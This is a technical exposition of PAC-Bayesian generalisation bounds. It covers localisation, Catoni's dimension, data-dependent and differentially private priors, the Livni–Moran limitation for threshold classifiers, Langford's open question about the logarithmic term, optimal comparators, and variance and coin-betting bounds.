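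The excess over R(h*) can shrink faster than 1/√n when the Bernstein condition holds. Let ρ(h) = R(h) − R(h*) be the excess risk of h, and let ρ̂(h) = R̂(h) − R̂(h*) be its empirical counterpart. The condition is that, for some constant K and every h, the mean square of the difference between the losses of h and h* on one example is at most Kρ(h). Predictors that are nearly as good as h* must then make nearly the same mistakes. If h* never errs, the condition holds with K = 1. If h* always predicts the true label but noise flips each observed label with probability 0.05, it holds with K = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

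Under this condition, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the mean square where Hoeffding's lemma uses the range, gives for λ = n/max(2K, 1)

E_S[exp(λ(ρ(h)/2 − ρ̂(h)))] ≤ 1.

The change of measure and Jensen's inequality then lead, as before, to

E_S[ρ(Q_λ)] ≤ 2 inf over Q of (ρ(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ).

Since λ is now proportional to n, the bound for a finite class is of order (ln M)/n. With 100 predictors, 1,000 examples and K = 1, it is 0.018 instead of 0.048.

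### Localisation

For continuous parameters, this last bound contains a factor of ln n that comes from the prior. Let P_t be the distribution with density proportional to exp(−tR(h)) with respect to P. By the integral formula for the free energy, with true risks in place of empirical ones, the infimum in the bound equals

(1/λ) ∫₀^λ ρ(P_t) dt.

If the risk is quadratic in d parameters near its minimum, ρ(P_t) is about d/(2t), so each doubling of t adds (d/2) ln 2 to the integral. The ln n factor comes from the number of doublings between the original prior, at t = 0, and the final inverse temperature λ.

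Catoni removes most of these doublings by using P_β, with β close to λ, as the prior. Nobody can compute this prior, but in an oracle bound that does not matter. The divergence from P_β is

KL(Q‖P_β) = KL(Q‖P) + βρ(Q) + ln E_P[exp(−βρ(h))].

Repeating the proof with P_β as the prior and moving βρ(Q) to the left side gives

(1/2 − β/λ) E_S[ρ(Q)] ≤ E_S[ρ̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ] + (1/λ) ln E_P[exp(−βρ(h))].

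The only terms on the right that depend on Q are the ones that the ordinary Gibbs posterior minimises. The learner can therefore go on using P, and P_β appears only in the proof. Setting β = λ/4 and comparing Q_λ with the fixed distribution P_β gives

E_S[ρ(Q_λ)] ≤ 3ρ(P_{λ/4}).

In the quadratic model, the right side is 6d/λ, with no logarithm.

In a finite class, localisation replaces ln M with the logarithm of the sum of exp(−λρ(h)/4) over the class, so predictors much worse than h* add little to the bound. If h* never errs and the other 99 of 100 predictors each have a risk of at least 0.05, then with 1,000 examples the bound on the average excess risk falls from 0.018 to 0.0014.

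A learner who wants a certificate has to bound the divergence from P_β using the data. Catoni does this by comparing P_β with a Gibbs distribution built from the empirical risk. Alquier knows of no application of the resulting bound to neural networks and notes that it requires tuning two parameters. Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor later studied a simpler case, in which the prior is P_λ and the posterior is Q_λ, with the same λ. The log density ratio is then λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) plus a constant, so

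KL(Q_λ‖P_λ) + KL(P_λ‖Q_λ) = λ[R(Q_λ) − R̂(Q_λ)] + λ[R̂(P_λ) − R(P_λ)].

Pinsker's form of the kl bound, with P_λ as the prior, limits both brackets on the same event, since P_λ is itself one of the allowed posteriors. With ℓ for ln(2√n/δ), solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

KL(Q_λ‖P_λ) + ℓ ≤ (√ℓ + λ/√(2n))².

The right side contains no unknown quantities and does not depend on the number of parameters. Dividing it by n gives the right side b of the kl bound. For n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 100, the inequality limits the divergence to 17, whatever the class. But the limit grows like λ²/(2n). At λ = 926 it is 539, whereas the ten-parameter example had a divergence of 20 from the ordinary prior at that λ. The method suits large models at high temperatures, provided the Gibbs posterior already fits the data well there.

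### Catoni's dimension and singular models

The argument that removes the logarithm does not require a quadratic risk. It is enough that ρ(P_β) falls like 1/β, and Catoni's dimension measures how large it is on that scale:

d_P = sup over β > 0 of βρ(P_β).

The localised bound becomes 12d_P/λ, while the bound without localisation is (2d_P/λ)(1 + ln(λ/d_P)). For the quadratic model, d_P is about d/2. With ten parameters, K = 1 and n = 1,000, localisation makes the bound slightly worse, 0.120 instead of 0.112, because its constant is larger. With n = 1,000,000, localisation roughly halves the bound, from 0.00025 to 0.00012.

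For models with redundant parameters, Wang and Yang replace d/2 with the real log canonical threshold ν, a quantity from singular learning theory. As ε tends to zero, the prior probability that the excess risk ρ(h) is at most ε shrinks like ε^ν, up to powers of ln(1/ε). In a regular model, ν = d/2. If the prediction depends on two parameters only through their product, and the excess risk is the square of that product, then ν = 1/2, although d/2 = 1.

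Catoni's dimension is the supremum of βρ(P_β) over all β. As β grows, βρ(P_β) tends to the other dimension, ν, so Catoni's dimension is at least ν. It can be larger because βρ(P_β) may exceed ν at some finite β.

Wang and Yang assume a Bernstein-type condition that also allows some unbounded losses. They prove that, with high probability, the excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most a constant times (ν ln n + ln(2/δ) + C)/n. The ln n remains because they do not localise the prior. For ReLU networks, they show that ν is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the trained network is.

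They also calculate ν for the problem of filling in a matrix's missing entries, where the matrix is modelled as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 20 matrix with true rank 2 and an inner dimension of 10, ν is 1,090, whereas half the number of parameters is 5,100. The constant C can cancel this advantage. Their upper bound on C is of order 10² × 1,020 times a logarithm, or about a million, whereas the smaller ν saves only about 55,000 at n = 1,000,000. The result is therefore more useful for describing the rate for very large samples than for guaranteeing the performance of a model of this size.

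### Learning the prior from data

The proof fails if the prior is chosen freely from the sample, so any method that uses the data to choose it must either limit the dependence or add a term to the bound to account for it. The simplest method is to list K priors in advance, choose among them after seeing the sample, and add ln K to the divergence. In the ten-parameter Gaussian example, using a prior of width 10 instead of 1 would raise the divergence from 20 to 41, whereas trying ten widths adds only 2.3.

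The learner can choose the prior much more freely by splitting the sample, training the prior on one part and computing the bound on the rest, an idea that Alquier traces to Seeger. However, this reduces the n in the bound. In the running example, if the learner trains the prior on half of the 1,000 examples and the empirical risk stays the same, the kl bound improves on 0.117 only if the divergence falls from 20 to below 6.8. Even at zero divergence, the bound is 0.094. The posterior then equals the prior, so the 500 remaining examples are a test set, for which the Chernoff bound gives 0.0775. For neural networks, too, PAC-Bayesian bounds with priors trained this way rarely beat the test-set bound.

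Differential privacy makes it possible to use all the examples for both purposes. A randomised procedure for choosing the prior is η-differentially private if replacing any one example multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most e^η. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved in 2018 that the kl bound holds for such a prior if its right side becomes

(KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ))/n + η²/2 + η√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

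For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, setting η to 0.1 is equivalent to adding 10.4 to the divergence, and setting it to 0.5 is equivalent to adding 149.

With such a small η, the prior can depend only weakly on the data. One private procedure draws the centre of the prior from a density proportional to exp(−τR̂(w)). Replacing one example changes τR̂(w) and the logarithm of the normalising constant by at most τ/n each, so η = 2τ/n. With η = 0.1 and n = 1,000, τ is only 50. In the quadratic model with ten parameters, a centre drawn with this τ has an average empirical risk 0.1 above the minimum, compared with 0.005 for the posterior at λ = 926.

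Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, object that sample splitting throws away what the first part of the data revealed about the prior's own risk. Let P₀ be a prior chosen without data, and train P₁ on the first half of the sample. They write the risk of the final posterior as

R(Q) = [R(Q) − R(P₁)/2] + R(P₁)/2.

P₁ is an ordinary posterior relative to P₀, so the bound on R(P₁) can use all n examples. The bound on the bracket has P₁ as its prior and can use only the second half of the examples. The two losses in the bracket partly cancel, so their difference can vary less than the loss of Q alone, and Wu and colleagues use a version of the kl bound that benefits from this. They then split the data further and apply the same decomposition to P₁.

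Their experiments used networks with Gaussian weights and 60,000 training images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The "reference predictor" in the table is a network trained on the first half. They bound its risk separately, using a method due to Zakaria Mhammedi and co-authors.

| Method | MNIST, test error | MNIST, bound | Fashion-MNIST, test error | Fashion-MNIST, bound |
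|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior chosen without data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior trained on half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| The same, with a reference predictor | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

In the eight-stage version, the first two stages used only 469 images each and the last used 30,000. On MNIST, the divergence per example fell from 0.031 at the second stage to 0.0006 at the last. However, every stage needs a separate bound with its own share of δ, and each bound includes half of the previous one. With only two stages, the recursive bound is therefore looser than the bound with a reference predictor, although the recursive method has a lower test error.

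The table compares methods under one training set-up and does not show the best each can do. Alquier reports that María Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors obtained a bound of 0.0279 on MNIST with a prior trained on part of the sample, far below the 0.408 in the table.

### A task that defeats every prior

Some easy learning problems have no good prior. A threshold classifier on the real line outputs 1 for every input above some number and 0 for the rest. Suppose one such classifier labels all the data correctly. If the learner puts its threshold at the smallest input labelled 1, it errs only on inputs between the true threshold and its own. With n examples, the probability that this region has mass above ε is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 examples, the risk is therefore at most 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

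Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution of inputs, with labels that some threshold fits perfectly, on which the PAC-Bayesian bound for the learner's own posterior is arbitrarily large. As *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) restates the result, either the divergence is arbitrarily large or the risk exceeds 1/4. This holds for every prior, including those that depend on the unknown distribution, as in localisation.

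A uniform prior on (0, 1) shows part of the difficulty. The appendix to *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* computes bounds for threshold classifiers with this prior. For one measurement, the thresholds that fit the sample fill the gap between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Spreading Q evenly over this gap gives a divergence of ln(1/length), where length is that of the gap. If 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over (0, 1), the divergence is about 7. If they all lie within an interval of length 10^−400, it is at least 921, and the kl bound is above 0.6.

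A prior that depends on the distribution could concentrate on that interval, so a different distribution is needed to make the divergence large. Suppose the inputs labelled 1 lie at distances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 2^−J from the true threshold, all equally likely, and the inputs labelled 0 lie at the threshold itself. A posterior spread evenly over the gap then has half its weight between the smallest input labelled 1 and the point halfway from it to the threshold. The distance from that input to the threshold varies from sample to sample over roughly J/n values, and one prior has to cover them all. The divergence for this learner is therefore at least about ln(J/n), which grows without limit as J increases, and other learners fail on other distributions.

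The obstacle also arises in higher dimensions. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) uses the theorem to show that a class can have learners with a controlled divergence only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every learner that predicts one example at a time, when some predictor in the class fits all the labels. For thresholds on N points it is about log₂ N, since the adversary can keep halving the range of possible thresholds. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line and for linear classifiers with any number of real-valued features.

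Reviewers of Livni and Moran's *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (NeurIPS 2020) objected that it used a PAC-Bayesian bound far from the tightest. According to the published meta-review, Livni and Moran replied that even Seeger's bound can fail. The general theorem makes this plausible, because its right side contains the same KL(Q‖P)/n term for every comparator, so changing the comparator cannot make an unbounded divergence finite.

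The problem is milder on a computer. A 64-bit number takes at most 2^64 values, so under a uniform prior each threshold has a divergence of 44. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the kl bound is 0.050, which is useful but far weaker than 0.003.

Another option is to let the prior depend on the inputs. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* considers 2n examples, with a random half used for training and the rest forming a "ghost sample" that exists only in the proof. The prior may depend on all 2n inputs but not on which half the learner saw. Thresholds can label 2,000 distinct points in only 2,001 ways, so a uniform prior over these labellings limits the divergence to ln 2,001 ≈ 7.6, wherever the points lie. The same idea gives bounds for every class of finite VC dimension.

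The theorem also applies only to the posterior that the algorithm produces, whereas a PAC-Bayesian bound holds for all Q, including ones the learner could never construct. Suppose the inputs have a continuous distribution, and let P be uniform over the 1,001 thresholds that bound 1,000 intervals of equal probability. P is a valid prior even though nobody knows these thresholds. Suppose the learner picks any threshold h that fits 1,000 training examples, and let g be an end point of the interval containing h. A point mass on g has a divergence of 6.9 from P. With probability above 0.998, no interval contains more than eight examples, so g makes at most eight training errors. The kl bound then limits the risk of g to 0.033. Since h and g disagree with probability at most 0.001, the risk of h is at most 0.034, with 95 per cent confidence overall.

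Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, turn this device into a general bound for a single trained predictor h. They take Q to be P restricted to a ball around h, containing the predictors whose gap between risk and empirical risk differs from that of h by at most ε. The divergence is then the log of the inverse of the ball's prior probability, and replacing h with Q changes the gap by at most ε. Up to a constant factor and a small confidence term, the gap is at most

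ε + √(ln(1/P(ball))/n),

for whichever ε makes this smallest. The ball depends on unknown risks, so a learner cannot evaluate the bound directly. For neural networks, Li and Xu derive a version that uses only the training sample, under an extra condition on the features that the network has learned. They leave open whether natural regularity properties of those features guarantee that condition.

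## How tight a bound of this form can be

If the posterior equals the prior, KL(Q‖P) is zero and the n examples in the bound played no part in choosing the predictor, so they are a test set. In this case the kl bound is looser than a good test-set bound. John Langford asked in 2002 whether this looseness is avoidable.

### Two test-set bounds

Suppose that a fixed predictor with risk p makes errors independently on n test examples. The probability of k errors or fewer is the binomial tail

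B(k, p) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^{n−i},

which falls as p rises. The binomial-tail bound limits the risk to the largest p for which B(k, p) ≥ δ, where k is the number of errors observed. It fails only if the predictor made so few errors that the tail at its true risk is below δ. The error counts for which this happens run from zero up to some number, and their total probability is itself one of these tails, so it is below δ.

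Langford calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight", and a short argument supports the description. Suppose another rule turns error counts into limits on the true risk and never gives a lower limit for more errors. If its limit for some k is below the binomial one, the true risk could lie between the two. The predictor would then make k or fewer errors with probability above δ, and the rule's limit would be below the true risk whenever that happened.

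The Chernoff test-set bound replaces the tail with the simpler estimate exp(−n kl(k/n, p)), which is never smaller. With probability at least 1 − δ, either R(h) ≤ R̂(h) or

kl(R̂(h), R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

so the risk is at most kl⁻¹(R̂(h), ln(1/δ)/n). (Foong and colleagues and Seldin print the inequality without the first alternative. It can then fail. On one flip of a fair coin the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 whatever the outcome, and for δ = 0.6 the right side is only 0.51.)

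The Chernoff bound holds for all losses in [0, 1], but the binomial tail requires losses of 0 or 1. A randomised predictor's loss on each example, averaged over Q, is fractional, so to apply the binomial tail one can draw a fresh predictor for each test example and count the errors.

The table compares the two test-set bounds with the kl bound at Q = P.

| Test data | Binomial tail | Chernoff | kl bound, Q = P |
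|---|---|---|---|
| 50 errors in 1,000, δ = 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.080 |
| 3 errors in 30, δ = 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.340 |
| No errors in 30, δ = 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.145 |

With no errors, the tail is exactly (1 − p)ⁿ, and the Chernoff estimate equals it. With 30 examples, the kl bound is much looser than either test-set bound.

### Langford's question

At Q = P, the right side of the kl bound is ln(2√n/δ)/n, which exceeds Chernoff's by ln(2√n)/n. Part of the excess arises because the kl bound also bounds the risk from below. A two-sided Chernoff bound has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and the kl bound exceeds it by ln(√n)/n.

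Langford's doctoral thesis lists as an open problem whether the logarithmic term can be removed. Maurer raised the same question two years later and did not know the answer. He also mentions bounds by Catoni and by Audibert and Olivier Bousquet that reduce the logarithm to ln ln n or remove it, but multiply KL(Q‖P) by a constant above 1. The larger constant outweighs the saving when the divergence grows faster than ln n.

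The question matters most for small samples. The term adds 0.080 to the right side of the kl bound at n = 30, but only 0.0001 at n = 60,000.

For posteriors that make no training errors, the kl bound already holds without its logarithmic term in n. Catoni's limiting bound in this case is 1 − e^(−a), where a = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n as before, and this equals kl⁻¹(0, a).

The proof of the Chernoff bound does not extend to other posteriors. For each predictor h, let V(h) be exp(n kl(R̂(h), R(h))) if the empirical risk is below the risk, and 1 otherwise. By Chernoff's estimate, P(V(h) ≥ x) ≤ 1/x for every x ≥ 1. A PAC-Bayesian proof has to control the average of V under the prior, but an average of variables that each satisfy this inequality need not satisfy it.

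For example, suppose there are three equally likely samples and three predictors with equal prior weight. On the first sample, V is 3, 1.5 and 1 for the three predictors, and these values rotate among the predictors on the other two samples. Each predictor satisfies the condition, since its V is at least 3 with probability 1/3 and at least 1.5 with probability 2/3. But the average of V over the predictors violates the condition, because the average is 1.83 on every sample and the condition allows a value that large with probability at most 0.55.

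Unlike a bound on tail probabilities, a bound on expected values still holds after averaging over predictors. The usual proof therefore works with the expected value of exp(n kl), which grows like √n. For this reason, Seldin says the direct derivation cannot be combined with PAC-Bayesian analysis. However, the example's numbers did not come from real error counts, so they do not prove the logarithm is necessary.

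### The best comparator for one sample

Foong and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked how small a bound from the general theorem can be, whatever the comparator. Write q for R̂(Q). A comparator Δ limits the risk to the largest p for which

Δ(q, p) ≤ a + (1/n) ln I_Δ(n).

Picking Δ after seeing the sample would not give a valid bound, but it shows the most that a good choice could achieve. Even then, the limit is never below kl⁻¹(q, a), the value of Catoni's bound at its best β.

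The proof has three steps. It starts from the fact that a convex function is the highest of all the planes that lie below it (given a mild continuity condition):

Δ(q, p) = sup over s and t of (sq + tp − Δ*(s, t)).

Here Δ*(s, t), the convex conjugate of Δ, is the smallest number that keeps the plane with slopes s and t below Δ.

The first step finds a lower limit on the moment term. Since Δ lies above each plane, I_Δ(n) is at least the exponential moment of that plane. It is also a supremum over all risks r, so it is at least the value at r = p. When the number of errors is binomial with error probability p, the expected value of exp(s × errors) is (1 − p + pe^s)ⁿ. Hence, for every s and t,

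(1/n) ln I_Δ(n) ≥ tp − Δ*(s, t) + ln(1 − p + pe^s).

The second step turns this into an upper limit on Δ. Rearranging the inequality and adding sq to both sides bounds the height of each plane at (q, p). Taking the supremum over planes gives

Δ(q, p) ≤ (1/n) ln I_Δ(n) + sup over s of (sq − ln(1 − p + pe^s)).

With s = −β, the expression in brackets is Catoni's comparator C_β(q, p), and its supremum is kl(q, p). So for every convex comparator,

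Δ(q, p) − (1/n) ln I_Δ(n) ≤ kl(q, p).

In the last step, take any p with kl(q, p) ≤ a. By the inequality just proved, Δ(q, p) ≤ a + (1/n) ln I_Δ(n), so the bound with comparator Δ cannot rule this p out. Its limit is therefore at least kl⁻¹(q, a). If q > 0, some Catoni bound attains this value, and if q = 0, Catoni's bounds approach it as β grows. (Foong and colleagues keep the supremum over r until later in the proof and then need a second conjugate. Setting r = p at once leads to the same inequality.)

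In the running example, this value is 0.1107 and the kl bound is 0.1173. The gap is wider for small samples. With n = 30, δ = 0.1, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a divergence of 1, the lowest possible limit is 0.161 and the kl bound is 0.232.

Foong and colleagues checked the theorem numerically in this last case and one other. They represented Δ by a small neural network constrained to be convex, and trained it to minimise the limit. The limit fell to the best Catoni value but no lower. Some of the trained functions looked quite different from C_β, so Catoni's comparators do not seem to be the only optimal ones.

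### When the sample is random

A valid bound needs a comparator fixed in advance. Because the inequality above holds on every sample, it also holds on average. For any data distribution, prior and learning algorithm, and any Δ fixed in advance,

E_S[limit from Δ] ≥ E_S[kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), a)].

The quantity on the right is the kl bound without ln(2√n), which Foong and colleagues call the "conjectured PAC-Bayes-kl bound". Nobody has shown that the risk lies below kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), a) for all posteriors with probability 1 − δ. The theorem proves only that the average limit from any comparator is at least this large. A learner can therefore use this quantity to judge how much a different comparator might tighten the bound.

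Suppose that training in the running example produces a divergence of 20 on half of the samples and 200 on the other half, always with an empirical risk of 0.05. The last row of the table uses the β that gives the lowest average.

| | KL = 20 | KL = 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), a), not a proved bound | 0.111 | 0.302 | 0.206 |
| kl bound | 0.117 | 0.306 | 0.211 |
| Catoni's bound, β = 1.65 | 0.124 | 0.307 | 0.216 |

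On each sample, some Catoni bound is tighter than the kl bound, but no single β does as well as the kl bound on average. The best single β is about 0.9 for the smaller divergence and about 2.1 for the larger one. Replacing kl with any other comparator could lower the average bound by at most 0.005.

(Foong and colleagues make the same point with n = 30, δ = 0.1, an empirical risk of 1/2 and a divergence of 1 or 100, but their formula lets Catoni's limit exceed 1. If we cap the limits at 1, the best β gives an average of 0.861 and the kl bound gives 0.887, so in that example Catoni's bound is the tighter one. They print 0.943 and 0.836. The second figure cannot be right, because it is below the lower limit from their own theorem, which is also 0.861.)

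The first of their two open problems is whether some comparator always attains the lower limit. If some comparator Δ does, the kl bound without its logarithm is valid, and the answer to Langford's question would be yes. The bound from Δ is proved, and it is never below kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), a) on any sample. If the two have equal averages, they must agree on almost every sample, so kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), a) is also a valid bound.

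The numerical evidence is mixed. Foong and colleagues trained convex networks on random pairs of empirical risk and divergence. When there were only two possible pairs, the average limit came close to the lower limit. In two cases with three possible pairs, training became unstable. They list several possible causes, including too small a network, too high a learning rate, and the nonexistence of such a comparator. Proving that none exists would still leave Langford's question open, because an argument that does not use the general theorem might remove the logarithm.

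At Q = P, the lower limit kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), a) is the Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail bound is strictly smaller whenever the predictor makes at least one error, so no comparator in the general theorem can reproduce it. With 50 errors on 1,000 examples, the general theorem cannot get below 0.069, while the binomial tail bound is 0.063. The second open problem is to find a PAC-Bayesian bound that reduces to the binomial tail bound at Q = P. Such a bound needs a different proof, or some information about the sample beyond R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P).

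### The Cramér function

The kl divergence plays this role because a zero-one loss is a coin flip. Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, find what replaces it for other losses. They assume that for every risk r there is a known reference distribution W_r with mean r whose exponential moments are at least as large as those of the loss. If a predictor has risk r, then for every t

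E[exp(t × loss)] ≤ E_{X∼W_r}[exp(tX)].

The optimal comparator is then

Δ(q, p) = sup over t of (tq − ln E_{X∼W_p}[exp(tX)]).

This is the Cramér function. The chance that the average of n independent draws from W_p is as far from p as q shrinks roughly like exp(−nΔ(q, p)). As before, the Cramér function is optimal in the sense that setting its moment term to 1 gives a value that no other comparator can improve on, but that value is not a proved high-probability bound.

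Among losses in [0, 1] with a given mean, coin flips have the largest exponential moments. When W_r is a coin flip, the Cramér function is kl(q, p), and we recover the result of Foong and colleagues.

Other reference distributions are valid for these losses, but give weaker comparators. By Hoeffding's lemma, W_r can be a Gaussian with variance 1/4. The Cramér function is then 2(p − q)², the lower bound on kl in Pinsker's inequality. Since 1 − p + pe^t ≤ exp(p(e^t − 1)), a Poisson distribution works too, and its Cramér function is p − q − q ln(p/q). This is the lower bound on kl that led to the formula R̂(Q) + √(2R̂(Q)b) + b. Both relaxations are looser because the Gaussian and Poisson distributions have larger exponential moments than the coin flip they replace.

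For bounds in expectation, Hellström and Guedj prove the version without a logarithm:

kl(E_S[R̂(Q)], E_S[R(Q)]) ≤ E_S[KL(Q‖P)]/n.

Catoni's comparator gives a bound of this type for each β. The expected risks are fixed numbers, so the best β is fixed too, and choosing it adds no penalty to the bound, unlike in the high-probability case. If the averages of R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P) were 0.05 and 20 in the running example, the expected risk would be at most 0.106, compared with 0.15 from the linear bound in expectation.

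They also give a high-probability bound with a different extra term. Let m be the smaller of KL(Q‖P) and the expected number of training errors, nR̂(Q). Their bound replaces ln(2√n) with

ln(π²(1 + m)²/3).

For n = 1,000, this is an improvement when m is below about 3.4. At m = 0, the term is 1.19 instead of 4.15. When there are no training errors, Catoni's bound is better still, because it has no extra term. In the running example, m is 20 and the term is 7.28, so the ordinary kl bound is better. Hellström and Guedj consider it an open question whether a constant can replace the logarithm in general.

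### An experiment with 30 examples

Holding out a test set harms the predictor when there are only 30 examples, but has little effect when data are plentiful. A PAC-Bayesian bound thus has its best chance of beating a test-set bound when data are scarce. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches on small synthetic tasks, tuning each as favourably as they could.

Each task was to predict a label of −1 or +1 from a single number between −2 and 2. They drew a random smooth function from a Gaussian process and used its sign as the label, keeping only tasks in which the two labels were about equally common. Each task had 30 examples, or 60 in a second version, and the failure probability δ was 0.1.

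They trained a neural network on 80,000 tasks to act as the learning algorithm, instead of choosing one by hand. This technique is known as meta-learning. Given the examples of a new task, the network produced a Gaussian posterior over the weights of a linear classifier, whose input features it had also learned. A similar network produced the prior from a subset of the examples, and the bound used only the remaining ones. Training minimised the average value of the bound over tasks, and also set any adjustable parts of the bound, such as Catoni's β or the whole comparator. For the test-set bounds, they trained a network to minimise the error on held-out examples. They fixed all of these parameters before the final evaluation on 1,024 new tasks, so the PAC-Bayesian bounds are valid for those tasks.

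The kl bound was the loosest. The values of Catoni's bound, the bound with a learned comparator and the unproved lower limit were almost identical. So on these tasks, any other comparator could improve very little on Catoni's bound with a single well-chosen β.

The best PAC-Bayesian bounds used 40 per cent of the examples for the prior, and were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound for any split of the data. But the binomial tail bound, with 40 per cent of the examples for training and the rest for testing, gave the tightest guarantees. For 30 examples, this split leaves 18 for testing. If a predictor makes one error on these, the binomial tail bound on its risk is 0.199 and the Chernoff bound is 0.244, so a PAC-Bayesian bound must be much tighter than the Chernoff bound to match the binomial tail.

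The test-set learner had the tightest guarantee but not the lowest risk. At the 40 per cent split, its true risk was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayesian learner, so someone choosing between the methods by their bounds would have picked the worse predictor. The test-set learner had trained on only 12 examples, whereas the PAC-Bayesian posterior could use all 30. Retraining it on all 30 might reduce its risk, but the test-set bound would not cover the retrained predictor.

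The comparison has limits. Foong and colleagues tried several splits and looked for the lowest average bound, but a learner who did this on a single data set would need a union bound over the splits, which would loosen the result. They also used only Gaussian priors and posteriors, and a learner rarely has 80,000 similar tasks to tune a bound on. With ordinary methods, PAC-Bayesian bounds may do worse. Langford had found that test-set bounds were tighter on real data sets of about 145 examples.

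### Attempts since 2021

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, remove ln(2√n) in a special case. They consider the event that the Chernoff bound fails for a predictor. If the predictor comes from the prior, independently of the sample, this event has probability at most δ. They then use the data-processing inequality, which says that two distributions cannot become easier to tell apart when both pass through the same operation. It limits how much more likely the event becomes when the predictor depends on the sample. For a finite class in which the smallest prior weight is P_min, and any α > 1, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all h,

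kl(R̂(h), R(h)) ≤ (ln(1/P_min) + (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/δ))/n.

As α grows, the factor α/(α − 1) tends to 1. If the prior is uniform, the limit is the weighted union bound with the kl divergence, which does not have the extra logarithm. If the prior is not uniform, the limit is looser than the union bound, because it uses the smallest prior weight in the class for every predictor.

In Guan and colleagues' experiment, with 50 linear classifiers and δ = 0.025, the right side of their bound at n = 100 is 0.076 in the limit of large α, compared with 0.106 for the kl bound. The union bound also gives 0.076. The result covers only single predictors, while the difficulty in Langford's question lies with posteriors spread over many predictors. Guan and colleagues still describe the question as open.

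*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (October 2026) also gives the kl bound with its ln(2√n) term. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have solved either open problem.

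## Bounds with other divergences and statistics

The general theorem uses the data only through R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which limits how tight the bound can be for any choice of comparator. A tighter bound has to use another statistic of the losses or another measure of the change from prior to posterior.

### The variance of the losses

The kl bound allows for the variance of a coin flip even when the actual losses vary much less. An empirical Bernstein bound uses their measured variance instead. Write ℓᵢ(h) for the loss of h on example i, and let

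V̂(h) = (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ(h) − R̂(h))², with V̂(Q) its average under Q.

Tolstikhin and Seldin's empirical Bernstein bound has a leading term of order √(V̂(Q)KL(Q‖P)/n) and a remainder of order KL(Q‖P)/n. They first bound the true variance by the empirical one, and then insert the result into a PAC-Bayesian form of Bernstein's inequality. A version with simple constants, derived below by another route, is

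R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(2V̂(Q)b + b²) + b,

where b is again (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. This is the refined Pinsker form of the kl bound with V̂(Q) in place of R̂(Q) under the root. It is never looser than that form, because V̂(Q) is at most R̂(Q)(1 − R̂(Q)) for losses in [0, 1]. The table compares it with exact inversion of kl for b ≈ 0.0271, as in the running example.

| R̂(Q) | V̂(Q) | Variance bound | kl bound |
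|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.437 | 0.413 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.413 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.363 | 0.413 |

The variance bound is tighter than the kl bound when V̂(Q) is below about 0.016 at an empirical risk of 0.05, or below about 0.12 at a risk of 0.3. Under the zero-one loss, V̂(h) equals R̂(h)(1 − R̂(h)), so the kl bound is usually tighter unless the predictors under Q differ widely in empirical risk. Tolstikhin and Seldin likewise found their bound much tighter than the kl bound when the variance is much smaller than the loss, which can happen in regression, and comparable otherwise.

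### A betting game

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) derives both kinds of bound from a single inequality about gambling. For each predictor h, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next loss will be above or below R(h). A stake of β multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + β(ℓᵢ(h) − R(h)). The mean loss is R(h), so the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The final wealth under the best constant stake, chosen in hindsight, is W*(h), which is large if R̂(h) is far from R(h).

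Jang and colleagues use a betting algorithm that comes close to W*(h) without hindsight. They combine it with Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for the whole course of a fair game, which can make such bounds hold at all sample sizes at once. For a single fixed n, algebra is enough. Write r for R(h). Every stake that cannot make the wealth negative turns the factor for example i into

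wℓᵢ(h)/r + (1 − w)(1 − ℓᵢ(h))/(1 − r), for some w in [0, 1].

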